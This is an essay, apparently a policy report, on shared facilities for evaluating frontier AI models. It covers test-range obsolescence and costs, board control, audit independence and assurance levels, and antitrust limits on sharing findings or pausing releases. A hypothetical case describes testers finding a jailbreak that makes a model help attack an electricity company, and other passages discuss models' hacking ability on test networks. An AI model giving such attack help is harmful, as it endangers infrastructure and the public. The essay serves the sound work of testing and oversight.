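If a test is four times too hard for current models and takes five months to build, it lasts 11 months once built if ability doubles every eight months, but only 4.4 months if ability doubles every 4.7. To last a year at the faster pace, it would have to start about 12 times too hard. These figures are only a guide, because AISI measured the doubling time on separate tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and results on a whole network may differ.

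Very hard tests also have a drawback, since a test that every model fails cannot rank them. Counting partial progress helps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and the next best model averaged 16, so AISI could tell them apart even though most runs did not reach the end.

A test that has become too easy for the leading models can still be useful for testing other developers' models. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A facility that tested trailing models as well as leading ones could therefore use each test range for several months longer.

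### Paying for the next test

Building a range like Zero Energy probably costs far more than running it. If five engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, spent five months on it, the range would cost about $417,000. At the median prices, the 23 successful runs by the two Astra models cost about $6,700 in model use. If an expert also spent two working days on each run, at $100 an hour, that would add $36,800. Running the tests would then cost about $43,500, roughly a tenth of the cost of building the range.

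Sharing is more attractive because tests go out of date quickly. If a range stays useful for six months and one developer tests two models on it, building it costs about $208,000 per model. If five developers each test two models, that falls to $42,000. If the range lasted five years, a single developer testing at the same rate would spend only $21,000 per model and have much less reason to share. AI developers might therefore share a test mainly because none of them could use it enough before it went out of date, whereas organisations share a cleanroom because it is expensive.

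Fees that covered only running costs would never pay for the next range. The French platforms handled renewal differently. The facility Hubert studied could charge its full costs, including wear on its machines. At the Pasteur Institute, fees covered only the running of the microscopes, and the institute bought new equipment itself. The Marseille platform lost its subsidy for running costs and was supposed to support itself from 2004, just as better technologies were overtaking its own. Genet and colleagues thought it would have to find outside customers or go back into a university laboratory.

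In the example with ten models, running costs come to about $22,000 a model and full costs to about $63,000. Charging the full amount for each test might discourage a small company such as C. Members' dues or a public grant could instead pay for building new tests, while fees covered running them. A developer would then pay for the expert time it used, but would not save money by skipping a test that the facility had already built.

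Renewing a range would also require a different kind of budget from renewing a cleanroom. A laboratory can buy a machine with one large grant and use it for years. But if a range takes five months to build and stays useful for 4.4 months, the engineers have to start the next one before the current one opens. The five engineers in the example would therefore be permanent staff, costing $1 million a year.

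## What changes when the facility judges its users

Dues or grants can pay the engineers who build new tests, but whoever pays to test an AI model may also care about the result. Customers may use it to choose a supplier, the developer's rivals may quote it in their advertising, and governments may use it to decide whether to restrict the model. Cleanrooms seldom have this problem. A start-up that makes a photonic chip at MESA+ leaves with the chip, and the laboratory has no reason to announce whether it works.

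Control of the board therefore matters much more at a testing facility than at NanoLab. Self-interested members of NanoLab's board could distort fees and purchases, but they could not make a bad chip look good. Developers on a testing facility's board could choose tests that their own models pass, or cut the budget of a team that had embarrassed them.

Developers could also hold back results. Suppose a facility tests ten models and four fail. If developers can veto publication and they block the four failures, the public sees only the six passes, even though every published result is true.

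### A founder's model fails

Suppose five developers have founded a facility, pay equal dues and have one board seat each. One of them, D, plans to release a model on Monday. On the Thursday before, the testers find a jailbreak that makes the model help with an attack on an electricity company. D calls the test unrealistic and wants another month of testing before anyone outside hears about the jailbreak, but still intends to release the model on Monday.

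Barring D from the vote would not make the board impartial. The other four members sell competing models, so they would gain from a delay, but they also know that their own models will be tested later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a published failure costs the developer $200 million and brings each of the other four $30 million in new business. If every member fails once over several years, publishing all the failures costs each member $200 million and brings in $120 million, so each would be $80 million better off if the board suppressed all the failures. The four rivals might therefore protect D in return for the same treatment later. These figures leave out any harm the model might cause to other people.

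**Control by members.** The best argument for leaving the developers in charge is that they would probably show more of their unreleased models to a body they controlled. They also understand the technology, and D might fix the fault sooner if it did not have to defend itself in public. But if the facility stayed silent, outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing or its members had voted to withhold what it found. Member control could work for private tests that help developers improve their models, but outsiders would have little reason to trust a safety certificate from such a facility.

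A government that controlled the facility would have no model of its own to sell, and with the right law it could order D to wait. Some developers want this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios expected critics to accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

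The best argument against government control is that officials have interests too. They may want D to stay ahead of foreign competitors, or may be about to buy its model. They can also be secretive, as the White House has been about its testing framework. If a bad result could block a release, developers would also have good reason to show the testers only what the law required.

A mixed board could divide its seats among developers, governments and outsiders such as scientists and insurers, with no group holding a majority. D would then need allies with quite different interests to suppress the result. But such a board could easily still be undecided on Monday. Its outside members might defer to the developers, who know more, and if a dangerous model got through, each group could blame the others.

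A mixed board looks like the best of the three, provided it never votes on an individual result. It could approve the tests, pass marks and publication rules before anyone submitted a model, then appoint a director for a fixed term to apply them. The director would tell D about the failure on Thursday and publish a short finding on the date set by the rules. D would decide whether to release the model, unless a law took that decision away.

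### Independence and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, sets out rules to keep such testers independent. Private auditors would check the whole company, including its models, security and decision-making. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before taking certain roles. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

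The proposal also advises auditors against depending heavily on one client's money. Other professions typically cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If five developers were a facility's only funders and paid equal dues, each would supply 20% of its income. Other sources would have to supply a quarter of the income to bring each developer's share down to 15%, and half to bring it down to 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. The notice period for leaving a facility would also help, since D could not stop paying the week after a bad result.

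When the facility issues a verdict, it also has to report how much the testers could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | $300,000–$600,000 |
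| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, internal records and staff in several departments | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any company decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

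The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described the top two levels as infeasible at the time. At AAL-1, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, so a pass means only that they found no obvious problem in the system they tested.

AAL-3 requires that auditors' pay come from someone other than the companies they audit. A facility that depended on members' dues could therefore never reach that level, however good its testers were. A government could solve this by collecting a compulsory levy and deciding itself how to spend it.

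The testers also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from poor auditors. To limit the industry's influence, many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

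The proposal favours a large pool of auditors, partly so that one weak organisation cannot become a single point of failure. This counts against a single shared facility, though such a facility could reduce the danger by letting outside teams repeat a sample of its tests. The proposal also deserves some caution, because many of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits.

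### Who sees the result, and when

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full audit report to a company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. The company could correct factual errors before the auditor finished the report, and the auditor would keep a record of the company's objections. Arbitrators would settle disputes over what to remove.

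According to UK AISI, members of the international network of government AI institutes agree that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. They have not settled how closely reports should follow a template or how much to reveal about dangerous methods. Their agreed principles do not cover a developer's right to delay publication.

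A facility would have to write that rule itself. It could treat the finding and the method separately. In D's case, the testers could report on a fixed date that the model's safeguards had failed, but keep the jailbreak secret until D had fixed the weakness. D could ask them to remove a trade secret or a dangerous detail, but not the conclusion. Without a fixed date, D could delay the report until after the model's release by repeatedly raising small errors.

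D might also withdraw its model halfway through the test, in which case the facility should say so publicly. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do. It also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes in important ways, so D could not advertise an old pass for a model it had since altered.

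D could sue the testers, who would have far less money to defend themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, though it warns against protection so broad that nobody is liable for harm.

### What the 1984 research act protects

If the other four developers helped decide when D released its model, they might also break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

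Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to make joint research less risky, and extended it to joint production in 1993. The act gives firms two main protections. Courts must use the rule of reason to judge a qualifying venture. And if the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can collect only their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, for conduct the notice covers.

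Under the act, the government can still sue, and a court can still find the venture unlawful. The act does not protect members who exchange information their research does not need about prices, costs, sales or marketing. It also does not cover agreements about how members market or distribute their products, with some exceptions.

The act would clearly cover a joint project to develop better AI tests, because that is research. Routine testing of members' finished models is less certain to qualify, because its purpose is to judge a product. A promise by all five members to hold back their models whenever any one model failed would probably fall outside the act.

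### Whether research ventures lead to collusion

Congress assumed that firms could cooperate on research and still compete in the market. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) tested this assumption in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, using ventures registered under the act. They could not observe secret agreements, so they looked at market shares.

Suppose three identical firms face the same demand as in the earlier two-firm example and each sell 15 units, so two of them together have 67% of the market. If joint research cuts those two firms' unit costs from $60 to $54, they expand to 18 units each, the third firm shrinks to 12, and the pair's share rises to 75%. If the pair instead use their meetings to restrict output to 10 units each, the price rises, the third firm expands to 20 units, and the pair's share falls to 50%. A fall in the members' share is therefore a sign of collusion, although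 large cost savings could offset the fall and hide the collusion.

Duso and colleagues estimated how joining ventures affected firms' market share, accounting for firms' choices about whether to join and how much to spend on research. They found strong evidence of collusion in large networks of direct competitors, where the same firms belonged to several ventures at once. Ventures between firms that did not compete appeared to make their members more efficient.

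Sovinsky and Helland (2018), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, studied ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. During that period, a policy change made collusion less attractive but did not alter the research benefits of a venture. If firms joined only for the research, the change should not have affected their decisions. Sovinsky and Helland found that it did, and concluded that this was consistent with some ventures serving a collusive purpose.

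Both studies infer collusion from its expected effects, and neither shows that a typical venture is used to hide collusion. But AI developers are building something close to the arrangement that worried Duso and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are planning a standards body together. A shared evaluation facility would give them a third place to meet, which is another reason to prefer a neutral operator that deals with each developer separately. Hiring an outsider would not be unusual, since Majewski found that consortium members are more likely to contract out their joint research when they compete directly.

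### The law on sharing findings and delaying releases in 2026

American developers can share safety findings, but they have little official guidance on how to do it. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, including information and data sharing. They had also withdrawn a 1993 health care policy that, as the American Action Forum explains, firms in other industries had used to judge which information exchanges were safe.

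Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the companies' requests for a waiver suggest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. The Chamber chose the experts and did not say how many replied, so the result is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

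An agreement to delay a release is much more dangerous legally. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares three versions:

- **Each developer decides alone.** This carries little antitrust risk, because there is no agreement.
- **Developers sign a formal pact to pause.** A court could treat the pact as a limit on output and condemn it per se.
- **Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses.** This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

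The last version most resembles a shared evaluation facility, and its danger comes from linking the developers' decisions. If a failed test affects only the model that failed, D's rivals have made no promises about their own products.

A good motive might not protect a pact from antitrust law. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation.

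That litigation has begun. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and other leading executives publicly agreed. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies within a week, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a narrow antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. These are allegations, but they show how little evidence somebody needs to bring such a case.

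The companies are unlikely to get an exemption soon. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and exemptions at once. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and that the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect their own position.

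European Union law reaches similar results through different rules. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring technical progress, benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. A separate regulation automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is 25% or less. The leading AI developers' combined share would probably be higher, so they could still share test methods but would have to be ready to justify the arrangement themselves. The exemption does not generally protect agreements to limit output or sales, so a joint delay would be risky in Europe too.

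Amodei could ask Washington for a waiver, but Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that "Europe has nobody to ask". The European Commission can give companies informal guidance on new questions, but this is much weaker than a waiver. Its leadership also doesn't seem to want less competition. In September, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that Europe's top antitrust official saw competition between AI companies as a way of reducing risk.

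A legal duty would remove much of the difficulty. Felstead points out that companies would not be conspiring if they stopped because a law required it. The EU has partly imposed such a duty. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to regulators, and a company can report to a regulator without making an agreement with its rivals.

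### What a facility needs to share

Testing requires rivals to exchange some information, but very little of it concerns their business. The table separates the information a facility needs from the information that could help its members collude. The handling rules are inferences from the law and from the arrangements at neutral laboratories.

| Information | Use in testing | Risk of collusion | Safer handling |
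|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and their faults | Makes results comparable | Low | Share with all members, or publish |
| Hazards and weaknesses common to many models | Lets every developer fix them | Low | Share without naming models |
| Incidents that have already happened | Helps others prevent a repeat | Low to moderate | Report causes and remedies, leaving out business details |
| Results for a named, unreleased model | Lets its developer improve it | High | Only the developer, and regulators where the law requires |
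| Release dates | Lets the operator schedule tests | High | Only the operator |
| Prices, customers and product plans | None | High | Do not collect |

Some warnings belong in more than one row. The warning "A new model can break into hardened networks" describes a hazard, but rivals also learn from it that somebody has a much stronger product on the way. The operator could describe the kind of attack and the defence against it without saying whose model it was or when it would go on sale.

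Competitors who share information through an intermediary can still harm competition. Agri Stats, a company that collected data from American meat producers and sent them reports, recently settled a case with the Justice Department. According to the American Action Forum, the department alleged that the company's reports had helped producers raise prices and cut output. An AI testing facility that told each member when the others would release their models could do similar harm, even if the members never spoke to each other.

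Keeping safety information within a small group can put outsiders at a disadvantage. ProMarket makes this objection to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so that they could secure their software. Members can protect their systems before their competitors can, and ProMarket warns that a court might see the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. A shared facility should therefore admit any developer that meets published conditions and send urgent warnings to developers that have not joined.

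The Frontier Model Forum is the best existing example of rivals sharing safety information. It has published guidance on reporting and responding to incidents and, in February 2026, an update on its information sharing. Its 2025 agreement covers threats and vulnerabilities, which are safer for rivals to share than prices or release dates, and nothing in its stated scope calls for members to exchange either of those. The exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot check that members stay within that scope.

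Adversarial distillation, or copying a model from its answers against its owner's terms of service, is a harder case. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help detect such copying. They have a security reason to cooperate, because copying can produce a powerful model without the original's safeguards, and a commercial one, because the copies compete with their products. Sharing the technical signs of an attack is easy to defend, but agreeing on which customers to cut off would be much closer to a boycott, so each company should make that decision alone.

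The Forum may be sharing too little. Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law has deterred a coordinated response to distillation, and notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that Congress could protect safety cooperation by copying the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Such an exemption could cover methods, hazards and incidents while leaving prices and release dates under ordinary law. Until Congress acts, a new facility could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before its members exchange anything.
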